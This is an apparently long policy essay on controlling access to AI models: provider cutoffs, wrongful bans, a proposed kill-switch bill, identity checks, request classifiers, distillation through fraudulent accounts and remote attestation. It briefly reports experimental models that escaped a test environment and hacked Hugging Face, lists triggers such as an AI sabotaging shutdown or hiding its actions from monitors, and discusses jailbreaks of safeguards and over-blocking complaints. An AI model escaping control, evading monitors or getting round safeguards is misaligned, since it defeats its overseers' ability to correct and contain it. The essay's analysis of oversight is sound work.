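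OpenAI's reversal makes the threat look like a bluff, but it may have worked. OpenAI had a motive to back down. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI didn't want to abandon such a popular tool while it was trying to raise revenue before going public. But SpaceX, which had paid $60 billion for Cursor, also had a reason to make concessions. OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections for how people use its models and their outputs, and that technical work by both companies made it possible. Outsiders can't tell who gave up more without the details of those protections, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the financial terms either.

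The threat was less blunt than it sounded. OpenAI gave eleven weeks' notice, which left time to negotiate. Constantin also points out that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by supplying their own API keys at standard prices, so the cutoff would have hurt SpaceX's business more than its users' work.

The worry about empty threats applies only to customers the provider can't easily do without. An ordinary user has good reason to believe a threat, since providers close millions of accounts with little effect on their revenue.

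### Other suppliers, and copies already made

A customer who loses one model can often use another. In January 2026, engineers at xAI found they could no longer use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through Cursor. Storyboard18 links this to Anthropic's terms, which prohibit customers from using Claude to build competing products. Tony Wu, an xAI cofounder, told staff that productivity would suffer, but that the change "really forces us to develop our own coding products and models". SpaceX absorbed xAI the next month and completed its purchase of Cursor in August, so xAI and Cursor now have the same owner. The purchase may have had nothing to do with the cutoff. Still, Anthropic was trying to keep a competitor from getting better at building programming tools, and it isn't clear that it succeeded for long.

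Unit 8200 seems to have moved even faster. According to Guardian reporting excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit apparently moved its intercepted calls out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian. If the sources were right, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but didn't stop it. That may have been all Microsoft wanted, and it's a respectable moral aim, but a government trying to prevent a harm would have to count the same result as a failure.

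Defenders of cutoffs can fairly reply that users can undermine any single company's restrictions by switching to another model. If a provider keeps a hacker's account open but refuses his requests for exploits, he will try another model just as he would after a ban. The replacement may also be worse, more expensive or slower to set up, and a few weeks' delay can give developers enough time to fix a vulnerable program. Unlike a narrower restriction, a cutoff also drives away harmless customers. Some of them may switch permanently to an open-weight model, where the provider can no longer see what they do.

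A harder limit is that a cutoff does nothing about weights people have already downloaded or stolen. It can only deny them the next version. OpenAI's notice to Cursor used this kind of pressure, which works quite well on businesses, since they will lose customers if their models fall behind, but badly on attackers, who may need nothing better than the copy they have.

### The cost of a mistake

On 17 April 2026 the chief technology officer of Belo, a financial technology company, complained online that Anthropic had suspended more than 60 of its accounts without warning. According to Financial Express, Anthropic said by email that its automated systems had detected many signals of violations and that staff had reviewed them, but it didn't say which rule Belo had broken. To appeal, Belo had to fill in an online form. Employees lost their past conversations and the connections between Claude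 and their other software. Belo also had Google's Gemini, but its staff couldn't transfer the conversations or connections to it.

Anthropic restored the accounts after more than 15 hours, and the officer, Pato Molina, said the suspension was apparently a "false positive". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) notes that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic found the error itself or reacted to the bad publicity. The quick repair is less reassuring if publicity prompted it, since most people whose accounts are wrongly closed can't attract that kind of attention. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) classifies the event as an AI incident, with the loss of service as the harm.

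Anthropic's own figures suggest that wrongful bans are not rare in absolute terms. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. That is 0.4% of all bans, but nearly 11% of appealed bans. If unappealed bans were wrong at the same rate, about 1.2 million people would have lost their accounts by mistake. The real number is probably much lower, because spammers and people running fake accounts have little reason to appeal, but it can't be determined from the published figures.

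Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. According to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, it received 52,000 appeals in that period and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. The number of bans grew about eightfold in six months, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Either the company's detection got worse or its reviewers became more willing to admit errors.

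These mistakes come from detection, not from the penalty, and a provider that wrongly suspects a customer will also wrongly slow that customer down or refuse their questions. But a milder penalty makes the mistake much less harmful. If Anthropic had first written to Belo's administrator and suspended only the accounts with the most signals, a false alarm might have meant an awkward morning for the company instead of a lost day's work for 60 people.

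### What a cutoff does well

Cutoffs are fast. Anthropic carried out the one in June in less than five hours. They are also simple, because a provider that refuses all requests to a model doesn't have to classify users or interpret prompts, so an attacker has no classifier to fool. Outsiders can also easily verify a cutoff.

A less obvious advantage of a shutdown is privacy, since it requires no new data about anybody. A narrow version of the June order would have required a huge number of harmless people to prove their status, creating records that someone could later steal or a government could demand. A narrow measure can therefore be more intrusive than a shutdown, because the enforcer has to learn so much about each person.

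Sometimes there is also no user to block. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. No customer had asked for this, so closing an account would have been pointless. If a model itself behaves dangerously and nobody yet understands why, the sensible response is to stop running it.

These advantages matter most when the possible harm is enormous and time is short. A company that suspects its model can help a novice release a deadly virus should cut off all access immediately rather than spend a week working out which of its users are biologists.

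### A rule for choosing

How much these considerations count depends on the numbers, and a simple formula makes the trade-off explicit. For each possible measure, work out

*p·H·(1 − e) + C*

and choose the measure with the lowest total. Here *p* is the chance that the harm will happen if nobody does anything, *H* is its size in dollars, *e* is the measure's effectiveness, meaning the fraction of the expected harm it prevents, and *C* is the collateral cost to everyone else. The first term is the harm that still gets through.

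In an invented example, a cutoff prevents 90% of the expected harm *pH* (*e* = 0.9) and costs bystanders $500 million. A narrow measure, such as a filter on certain requests, prevents 60% (*e* = 0.6) and costs them $20 million. Counting the remaining harm, the total cost is 0.1·*pH* + $500 million for the cutoff and 0.4·*pH* + $20 million for the narrow measure. These are equal when 0.3·*pH* = $480 million, so the break-even point is *pH* = $1.6 billion.

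| Expected harm if nobody acts (*pH*) | Total with the cutoff | Total with the narrow measure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $550 million | $220 million | Narrow measure |
| $1.6 billion | $660 million | $660 million | Equal |
| $10 billion | $1,500 million | $4,020 million | Cutoff |

An expected harm of $1.6 billion could mean a 10% chance of a $16 billion disaster or a 1% chance of a $160 billion one. In the first row, the cutoff is even worse than doing nothing, which would cost $500 million.

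The break-even point for any two measures is the difference in their collateral costs divided by the difference in their effectiveness, so it is very sensitive to *e*. If attackers can switch to other models and the cutoff prevents only 70% of the harm, the difference in effectiveness falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the break-even point triples to $4.8 billion. If the cutoff is no more effective than the narrow measure, it is never the better choice, however large the harm. If Anthropic was right in June that many other models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, the shutdown's *e* against that particular harm was close to zero.

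A short cutoff can be right even if a long one would be wrong, provided it ends when a narrower measure is ready. Suppose the $500 million is the cost of a 20-day cutoff, or $25 million a day, and the narrower measure takes two days to build. Until then, the only alternative to a cutoff is to do nothing. A two-day cutoff costs $50 million and prevents 90% of the harm expected in that period, so it is worthwhile if that harm exceeds about $56 million.

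The formula has weaknesses. For a new kind of danger, nobody knows *p* to within a factor of ten, and an official who wants a shutdown can always find a large enough *H*. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $160 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1.6 billion, though many people would reasonably pay extra to avoid the larger disaster. And the person deciding may not bear all of *C*. In a cutoff, Anthropic loses sales but doesn't bear the loss from its customers' wasted work, and a government official bears neither loss. Both will therefore choose cutoffs too often unless someone makes them count other people's losses.

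### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would write a choice of this kind into law. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the companies themselves, not the government, would carry out any order from the Department of Homeland Security.

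The version of the text on Lieu's website, from the U.S. House of Representatives, covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department would have to make these companies maintain the ability to do four things:

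- stop the system from answering requests;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

Only the third is narrow. The bill also lists milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version, but the department would only have to *consider* requiring companies to prepare for those. Some press accounts wrongly describe every step as compulsory. If the department didn't require preparation for the milder steps, companies might have only the drastic ones ready in an emergency.

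The department could issue an emergency order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four such incidents:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
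- "loss of control", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify its compliance by audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but asking would not suspend the order, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

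The fines go up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so even the smaller fine could exceed its daily revenue from it.

The bill's procedure is more careful than the one Lutnick used in June, though the bill would probably not have authorised that shutdown. Amazon had found a way round a model's safeguards, but nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model pursuing its own goals. The bill is mainly about systems that escape their operators' control, and less about people who misuse a system that works as designed. Even so, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that the sponsors mentioned the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as part of their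 case.

Rep. Ted Lieu's bill may not even cover the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", which means deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws, while the breach began during such a test. OpenAI had also not released the model involved, and the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer for the government could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer a test, even if it began as one. Congress would be wiser to settle this in the text than to leave it to a court.

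In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, doubts that the government could use the law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack and thinks officials are more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, a "false baseline of safety". His point about speed is good for attacks that last minutes, but the Hugging Face breach involved a model that its developer needed to contain, and a prepared shutdown procedure helps the developer too. The danger of misuse is harder to dismiss after June, although a law with defined triggers and appeals gives officials less freedom than the broad export powers they already have. *Reason* also relays concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident, but it probably wasn't drafted in response to the breach,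 because the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part.

In his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu describes the threat in terms of "advanced closed-weight models". A shutdown power can work on these models, but no order to a company can reach the copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

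On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican, had tried and failed in September to speed up a kill-switch bill (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*). The three measures that congressional leaders cleared for the annual defence bill in early December dealt with chips and chipmaking equipment instead (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). If the session ends first, Lieu will have to reintroduce his bill in a House that his party controls, where he will be part of the Democratic leadership. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for several kinds of AI regulation, but expects divided government to make the scope and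 timing of any law uncertain.

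## Checks at the provider's server: who is asking, and for what

To suspend one dangerous user, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require, a provider must be able to tell that user apart from everyone else. If it hosts the model, it can look for evidence in what it knows about the account and in the text of the user's requests. It uses the account information to enforce rules about foreigners or banned companies, and relies mostly on the requests to enforce rules about hacking or biological weapons.

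### What a provider can learn about a customer

The easiest signal to collect is the network address, which arrives with every request. Commercial databases match blocks of addresses to countries, so the provider can see roughly where a connection joins the public internet. A customer who uses a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another computer, will seem to be wherever that computer is. Many people use VPNs for innocent reasons, including travelling employees whose company routes their traffic through head office.

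A payment card also shows the country of the bank that issued it. That is weak evidence of the cardholder's nationality, and if a company card pays for the account, it provides no information about the employee using it. Cards are more useful for linking accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists shared payment methods among the signs that many separate accounts belonged to one operation by DeepSeek.

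Anthropic has started asking some customers for identity documents too. Its *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check, run by a contractor called Persona Identities, in which the customer photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and sometimes takes a live selfie. Passing the check shows that a person with that face had that document on that day, but not who uses the account a month later. It may not show nationality either. American states issue driving licences to foreign residents, so a licence that satisfies Persona doesn't establish whether its holder is a "foreign person". A foreign passport doesn't establish this either, because its owner may also be an American citizen or permanent resident.

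An organisation has to supply its legal name, address and registration number, and photo identification for whoever applies. The provider can be fairly confident that the company exists and that a real person is accountable for it. But anyone can register a new company cheaply in many countries, and the public register often omits the company's ultimate owners.

Ownership is the hardest of these facts to establish, even when the paperwork is honest. Suppose a company from a banned region owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of the customer. Multiplying the stakes gives 36%, so the customer passes a 50% test. The customer fails if the provider instead traces control down the chain, because the banned company controls the holding company, which controls the customer. US sanctions rules use the second method. A provider that does the same still has to find out who owns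 how much, and the customer may be the only party willing to supply that information.

### Location, residence and nationality

A provider can use network addresses and payment cards to sort people by where they are and where they bank, but an access rule may depend on where they live permanently or which passport they hold. The people in this table are invented.

| Person | Present location | Permanent residence | Nationality | Did the June order cover them? |
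|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student on a visa in Boston | United States | India | Indian | Yes |
| Engineer with a green card in Seattle | United States | United States | Indian | No |
| Teacher in Berlin | Germany | Germany | American | Yes |
| Tourist in Tokyo | Japan | United States | American | Yes |

The student and the engineer may both have American network addresses, American bank cards and Indian passports, but of the two, the order covered only the student. It also covered the two Americans abroad, because it restricted destinations as well as people. A provider would therefore have needed to know the customer's location, nationality and immigration status, and to recheck the location whenever the customer travelled.

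### The people behind a customer's account

The checks described so far cover only the account holder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that compliance extends to requests from internal tools and autonomous agents, and that a deemed export can occur if foreign employees, contractors or affiliates use a controlled model even indirectly. When an agent reviews code overnight, nobody types its requests, and it isn't obvious whether the relevant nationality is that of the engineer who set it up or the colleague who reads its findings.

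The customer is better placed than the provider to check a user's citizenship or immigration status. American employers already record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work, because immigration law requires it. A provider could make access conditional on the employer applying the rule to its own staff, much as Lutnick's list of approved organisations did in June. But enforcement would then depend on the diligence of thousands of companies, and a company that resells the model in its own product may know only its users' email addresses.

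This distance can also hurt users who want the provider to know who they are. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user complained that Claude's security filter was stopping most of their prompts. They applied to Anthropic for an exemption, and Anthropic told them to ask Cursor, which didn't offer one yet. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company has since created an enrolment link that platforms can give their users, though only some support it.

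### Proving eligibility without giving a name

For most access rules, the provider only needs the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this person a citizen or permanent resident?", and not the person's identity. An attribute credential is a signed digital statement that answers such questions without revealing the rest of the person's identity documents. An issuer vouches for the facts, a holder keeps the credential on a phone, and a verifier, in this case the AI provider, checks it.

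1. The issuer, perhaps a passport office, checks the person's papers once and writes down the answers to likely questions.
2. It pairs each answer with a different random number, hashes each pair, and signs the list of hashes together with a public key that belongs to the holder's phone.
3. When the person signs up, the provider asks one question and sends a fresh random message.
4. The phone returns the signed list and the one answer with its random number. It also signs the provider's message with a private key that never leaves the phone.
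5. The provider hashes the answer and number, finds the result in the list, and checks both signatures.

This is called selective disclosure, because the other answers stay hidden behind their hashes. Without the random numbers, the provider could guess the hidden answers by hashing "yes" and "no" for every question and seeing which results were on the list. The fresh message stops someone from recording one successful check and replaying it.

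Two providers that compared records could still tell from the matching signed list that they had the same customer. The issuer can prevent this by giving the phone a batch of single-use credentials. Alternatively, the phone can use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that it has a valid signature without showing the signature.

Revocation creates a similar problem. If someone loses their phone or their residence status, the issuer has to cancel the credential. It could publish a list with one numbered entry per credential, which every provider downloads whole so that the issuer can't see which entry the provider checks. But the provider needs the entry's number to check it, and that number makes the credential identifiable again. Credentials that expire after a few days need no list, although the phone must then keep getting new ones from the issuer.

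Too much anonymity would also help people who sell access. If a provider can't tell one eligible person from another, a single accomplice could approve thousands of accounts. The usual remedy is to give each person a pseudonym that stays the same at one provider but is different at every other. The provider could then limit each person to one or two accounts without learning their name. A seller could still borrow accomplices' phones, but would need many more accomplices.

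By late 2026 governments and companies have built many of the necessary parts. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the wallet must support selective disclosure. Some American states issue driving licences on phones, and Apple and Google let Americans make a digital ID from their passport, mainly for airport security. But the United States doesn't appear to have a widely used credential that shows only that the holder is a citizen or permanent resident, which Anthropic would have needed in June. Anthropic wouldn't accept one in its identity check anyway, because it requires a physical document and rejects digital and mobile IDs.

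### What identity checks cost

According to Anthropic, Persona holds the images from an identity check on its own systems, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to decide an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images or train models on them, but will disclose data in response to valid legal process. Documents stored with a contractor can still be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that about 70,000 users might have had photos of their identity documents exposed through a company that handled its customer support. With an attribute credential, a theft from the provider could expose only a "yes".

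Document checks also shut out people whose papers are missing, expired or damaged. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, but many of them also have no internet access, so a document check would exclude fewer would-be AI users than that. A survey published in 2024 by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, and its partners is more relevant to a rule about American citizenship. It found that about 21 million voting-age American citizens could not readily produce proof of citizenship. A strict nationality check would treat all of them as foreigners until they found their papers. Attribute credentials don't solve this, because the issuer has to see the papers first.

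### How Anthropic filters requests to Fable 5

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 under stricter safeguards. Anthropic trains it to decline some requests, but an especially important safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous material in what the model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the areas they cover:

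- offensive hacking techniques, such as building malware;
- much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology;
- distillation, including attempts to extract the model's summarised reasoning;
- a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a document the user has never opened can trigger a block. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request normally goes to a weaker model (Opus 4.8 for hacking, Opus 5 for biology and chemistry), which has its own filters and may also refuse. The user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer. The conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off this "fallback", the conversation pauses instead.

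Companies that build on the model have to do more of this themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a developer has to request the fallback on every call. Otherwise the customer gets a refusal, which usually names a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the classifier blocks a streamed answer before any text appears, the weaker model's answer starts instead, and the developer has to check the usage record to learn which model wrote it. Users of another company's product may therefore never learn of the switch unless that company tells them.

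At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that it blocked before any answer appeared. It now charges for these requests when they concern biology, distillation or frontier-model development, but still not when they concern hacking. The charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic says its false-alarm rates are lowest in the areas where it charges. A small fee is a sensible deterrent to someone who sends thousands of probes, and one mistaken charge does little harm to anyone else.

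### The safety margin

Such a classifier can be pictured as scoring each request by how dangerous it looks and blocking everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low enough to block requests that are probably benign, and calls this a "safety margin". It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In its June statement about the shutdown, Anthropic cited users' complaints that the safeguards were too broad as evidence that the safeguards were strong.

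Because of the margin, some jailbreaks only get the model to answer requests that the filter should have blocked but that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls these "minor". A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such tasks. Anthropic classified the technique Amazon reported in June as minor because it exposed only routine defensive work.

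This is a reasonable defence, since any filter with a margin will have some leaks that don't matter. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which decides where the margin ends. The company has proposed a scoring system that other firms and governments could share. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The heavy weight on existing tools favours Anthropic's position in its June dispute with the government, but a common scale would at least help resolve future disputes faster.

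Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The percentage covers one known technique, so it isn't a success rate against hackers in general. An attacker who can keep trying also has a better chance of getting through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% after 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a hundred blocked requests in a row ought to attract attention, so a provider also needs to watch accounts over time.

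Anthropic says that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A request filter has the same problem as the ownership check described earlier, but the problem can be far worse because attacks may be much rarer than banned companies. Suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99% of the blocked requests are therefore harmless (over-blocking), while 1% of the harmful requests get through (under-blocking).

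To get over-blocking down to half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 without letting more attacks through. A provider can get close more cheaply by rechecking flagged requests with a slower, better method, such as a larger model or a human reviewer. The second row below assumes that this recheck confirms 95% of the harmful requests and clears 99% of the harmless ones.

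| Method | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Over-blocking | Under-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 99 | about 10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| Classifier, then second check | 94 | about 100 | 52% | 6% |

The second check spares 9,900 people and lets five more attacks through. That tradeoff would be easy to accept for phishing emails but might be terrible for recipes for a pandemic virus. The table's figures also depend on the two checks making different mistakes, which is less likely if both learned from similar examples.

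False alarms are also spread unevenly across users. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks one request in a thousand on average, which makes 10,000 false alarms. If 100,000 of the 10 million requests are ordinary security work and these attract 9,000 of the false alarms, security engineers would have 9% of their requests blocked, and everyone else about 0.01%. Most customers would hardly notice the filter, but a few professions would find it unusable. Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

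Publicly available figures don't allow the same calculation for Fable 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's launch claim that fallback occurs in under 5% of sessions. This isn't a false-alarm rate, because it includes correct blocks and a session can contain many requests.

A single flag also shouldn't close an account. In the example, one flag raises the odds that a request is harmful from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. A second, independent flag for the same activity would raise them to about 10 to 1. But a harmless security researcher who triggers the filter once will probably trigger it all week for the same reason, so those flags aren't independent. Fallback suits this uncertainty because it gives the researcher a weaker answer at once, and the provider can look for other evidence before it takes stronger action.

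### Complaints in the autumn of 2026

Two groups complained about Claude's filters that autumn, although the evidence so far is mostly their own accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports claims from multiple users that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, or the model Opus 5.5 was blocking innocuous reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form). Some game developers said that Claude had refused to work on their own projects. The cause may be a written instruction that allegedly tells the model not to recreate specific existing games. If so, the refusals come from how the model interprets a rule, not from a classifier, and a developer remaking their own old game would look the same to the model as someone cloning another person's.

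The other complaint came from Jiahao Shao, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He said he had used an open model to generate training examples and Claude to manage the process. By his account, Anthropic's system flagged this as training a competitor, switched him from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, ended his sessions, and blocked work on two common fine-tuning methods. The Russian technology site iXBT covered the story under the headline *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения* ("Anthropic has begun blocking paying users en masse when they attempt training"), but it described only Shao's case and noted that Anthropic hadn't commented.

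Shao's story is plausible, because a program that sends Claude a steady stream of tasks and collects the results looks like distillation from the outside, and a provider can't easily see that the training examples came from a different model. But without Anthropic's explanation, nobody can tell whether the filter made a mistake, applied a rule he disliked, or reacted to something he left out.

### Looser filters for verified security workers

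False alarms fall heavily on a few professions, so a provider can reduce them by verifying the identity of people in those fields and relaxing the filter for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for cybersecurity, where a defender testing a network may ask the same question as an attacker.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added tiers and gave the highest one a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview.

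OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol but keeps the ordinary safeguards on the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Approved organisations can get Daybreak Red, which also reduces refusals on Astra and includes the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber. The strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval, and API requests for it must come from an approved network address. OpenAI leaves the relaxed filter off by default, and an approved programmer switches it on only for work that needs it, so unrelated requests from the same person still get the usual safeguards.

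Anthropic moved towards the same arrangement. In October it replaced a single level of exemption with three, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and included Mythos 5.1 in the programme. Individuals on a paid plan can apply only for Defense. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation with the US government. The company is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about those in places where someone could compel them to share their access.

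Both companies also restrict what approved customers can pass on. OpenAI forbids them to resell Daybreak or build it into products for others. Anthropic lets an approved company apply to do security work for clients, but the company's own staff must operate the model. The clients may receive only finished work, such as a report or repaired code, and may not prompt the model or see its raw output. This is a practical answer to the problem of invisible users because only the approved company's staff have access to the model.

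Verifying identity gives the provider someone to hold responsible, which deters people who fear prosecution, but it doesn't reveal what anyone intends, and it makes approved accounts worth stealing. Anthropic has therefore told Defense customers to adopt login methods that resist phishing and to stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. Until then, their keys expire every seven days, so a thief could use a stolen key for a week at most, which is still long enough to find quite a few software flaws.

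An independent researcher who finds flaws for a living can't apply for either company's highest tiers, whatever their record. This may be justified for the most dangerous models, since a company is easier to inspect than a person, but it will exclude some of the best defenders.

### Resellers, false accounts and distillation

People a provider has banned can buy access from an approved customer or open accounts under false names. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers offer it there through large networks of accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed its customers' ordinary requests with distillation, which made the distillation harder to spot.

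In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in this way. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 13 million by MiniMax, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Four months later it accused operators connected with Alibaba of a larger campaign. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers in a letter that this campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

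A limit on each account wouldn't have stopped the campaign. Those numbers work out to an average of at most about 26 exchanges a day per account, which a busy programmer can easily exceed. The requests also looked ordinary. Anthropic says that a prompt asking for expert data analysis with clear reasoning, for example, becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Its investigators therefore looked for connections between accounts, such as shared network addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. While MiniMax's campaign was still running, Anthropic released a new model, and nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

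These figures come from the company making the accusation, and they include only what it detected. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that they don't measure how widespread the practice is in China. But the US government supports the general charge. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The warning says Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. If that is right, neither the ban on Chinese customers nor Fable 5's filter against distillation stopped Moonshot.

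Better identity checks would make false accounts more expensive. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. Attribute credentials with one pseudonym per person would go further, because a network of 20,000 accounts might then need thousands of accomplices. But these credentials wouldn't help against a reseller that opens one large business account and hides its customers behind it. To detect such a reseller, a provider has to compare the account's traffic with the business the account holder claims to run.

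The three agencies also recommend "subtly" altering answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. This conflicts with the practice of telling users when a filter intervenes. Anthropic had already abandoned its own version, the secret downgrading at Fable 5's launch, which according to *Behold Mythos!* affected prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Secret alteration would be easier to defend if a provider used it only on accounts it had linked to a campaign through several independent clues. Used on single flagged requests, it would mostly give bad answers to ordinary customers like those in the base-rate example, who would have no reason to doubt them. Distillers would be better prepared, since the agencies report that distillers already test the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

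## Remote attestation: proving what software a machine is running

After the June shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter to stop the technique Amazon had reported. Officials could test the filter by sending requests to Fable 5, but they couldn't see which of the company's servers had it. A dishonest provider could install a strict filter on the servers that answer its regulator and leave the old one on the rest. Remote attestation is a good way for someone outside the data centre to check what software a particular machine has loaded, but an access rule usually depends on other facts too.

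### How the protocol works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the source of the usual names for the parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it in 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document and not a standard. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to send data to the machine. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party.

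Suppose a regulator plays both of these roles and wants to check one of a provider's servers.

1. The regulator sends the server a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The server's hardware retrieves the measurement it made at start-up, when it hashed the software as it loaded.
3. The software in the TEE creates a new pair of keys for this session and keeps the private one in protected memory.
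4. The hardware signs the measurement, the nonce and the public session key with its attestation key, a private key that should never leave the chip.
5. The regulator checks the signature, looks for the measurement on its list of approved ones (the reference values), and makes sure that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. If all of this is in order, the regulator encrypts its further messages to the session key, so that only the software it has just checked can read them.

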